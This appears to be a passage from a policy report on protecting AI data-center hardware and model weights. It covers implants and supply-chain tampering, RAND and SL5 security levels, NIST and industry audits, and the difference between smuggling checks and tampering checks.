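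This is good evidence that a large company can check every machine it deploys. But an audit shows that Apple followed its procedures and doesn't measure what share of implants the images would reveal. Like other factory records, the images would not expose a change made before Apple took them. Apple also designs these servers and their main chips itself, so it has references that a buyer of NVIDIA hardware would struggle to get.

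Apple expects that a small, sophisticated attack might still get through, so it limits what such an attack could achieve. Each request goes to a subset of servers chosen without information about who sent it. An attacker who had altered one server could read a small portion of the requests but couldn't direct a particular person's requests to that server. Apple calls this approach "target diffusion". It protects users' data well but would do less to protect a model whose weights are on every server.

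In 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* stresses that Apple keeps complete control of the software there. That control is valuable, but it doesn't by itself show that nobody has altered the hardware.

### What security standards recommend

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, contains the most influential recommendations for AI laboratories. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3, aimed at criminal groups and insiders, calls for reputable hardware suppliers and routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices. Level 4, aimed at most operations by capable governments, requires security audits of the code in all hardware, and RAND considers GPUs and network cards an especially large gap.

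Level 5 is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable governments treat as top priorities. It requires frequent, meticulous inspections (for example, weekly) of every device in an isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. It also limits hardware to a short list of trusted suppliers. At 15 minutes per server, inspecting 10,000 servers weekly would take about 63 full-time inspectors, so the rule is much easier to follow in a small facility. RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. The experts it consulted disagreed about the top levels, and some thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers.

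*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns level 5 into draft requirements. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

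The draft also calls for organizations to assess a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them, to check whether security features work, such as whether the chip rejects unsigned firmware. An accelerator with an implant beside it could pass this assessment. For inspections that do look for tampering, the draft repeats NIST's general rule, under which an organization inspects at random, at set intervals, or when there are warning signs such as a change of packaging, factory or supplier. The organization decides which components to inspect and how often, so it could comply with a sample far too small to find a few altered servers.

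Government guidance specific to AI data centers is still at an early stage. In July 2026, NIST published a draft analysis that names backdoors in servers, accelerators and network equipment as a threat and describes the supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. NIST's agenda for a workshop that month (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for level 3, the level 5 draft and a separate government framework. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that governments map AI data centers' dependence on Chinese components and then reduce it. That could remove some opportunities for seeding, but equipment would still be vulnerable in trucks and warehouses elsewhere.

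The Open Compute Project, a data-center industry group, started independent audits of hardware and firmware in 2023 and added a set of security requirements in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. These audits can find weaknesses in a product's design, but they don't show whether someone altered a particular unit in transit.

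Another approach is to build hardware that is easier to inspect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built equipment with as few features as possible, for uses such as national security. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) goes much further with a device for arms inspectors. Its signal path uses about 500 common parts, each about a centimeter across, so inspectors can X-ray, test or destroy any of them. By comparison, a Vera Rubin unit of two GPUs and a CPU has about 17,000 components. Nobody can build a competitive GPU server from 500 simple parts, but a simpler BMC might be feasible.

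### Checks against smuggling

Many recent proposals for inspecting AI chips address smuggling by confirming that a chip is still where its owner said it would be. A tampering check instead looks for alterations to the chip. Neither check can replace the other, because a smuggled server may be genuine and a server with an implant may still be in the right rack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists counting and identifying chips separately from checking that nobody has modified them. It describes the second task as easy if the chips already have good tamper-evident features, but the record of seals suggests that such features are hard to get right.

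Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to check a chip's location. Inspectors can compare a random sample of serial numbers with export records, or a trusted server can measure how quickly a chip answers a message, which shows the farthest away it could be. The second method works only once the chip is installed and connected. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. Chen (2026) reports in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that NVIDIA has also been tightening its checks.

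Serial numbers are weak evidence for either purpose. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to Supermicro had helped smuggle servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with the original machines' labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming that the equipment works and, for stronger evidence, checking a running chip's identity cryptographically. The cryptographic check would expose a non-working replica but not an implant on the board, because the genuine GPU would still pass.

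The two kinds of inspection can share a visit, since both need random selection and access at short notice. But one proposed smuggling check could make tampering easier. Avellar and Grunewald suggest ordering owners to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, with spare chips replacing them in the meantime. The returned chips and the temporary spares will both have been outside the owner's control, so the owner should inspect them all like new deliveries.
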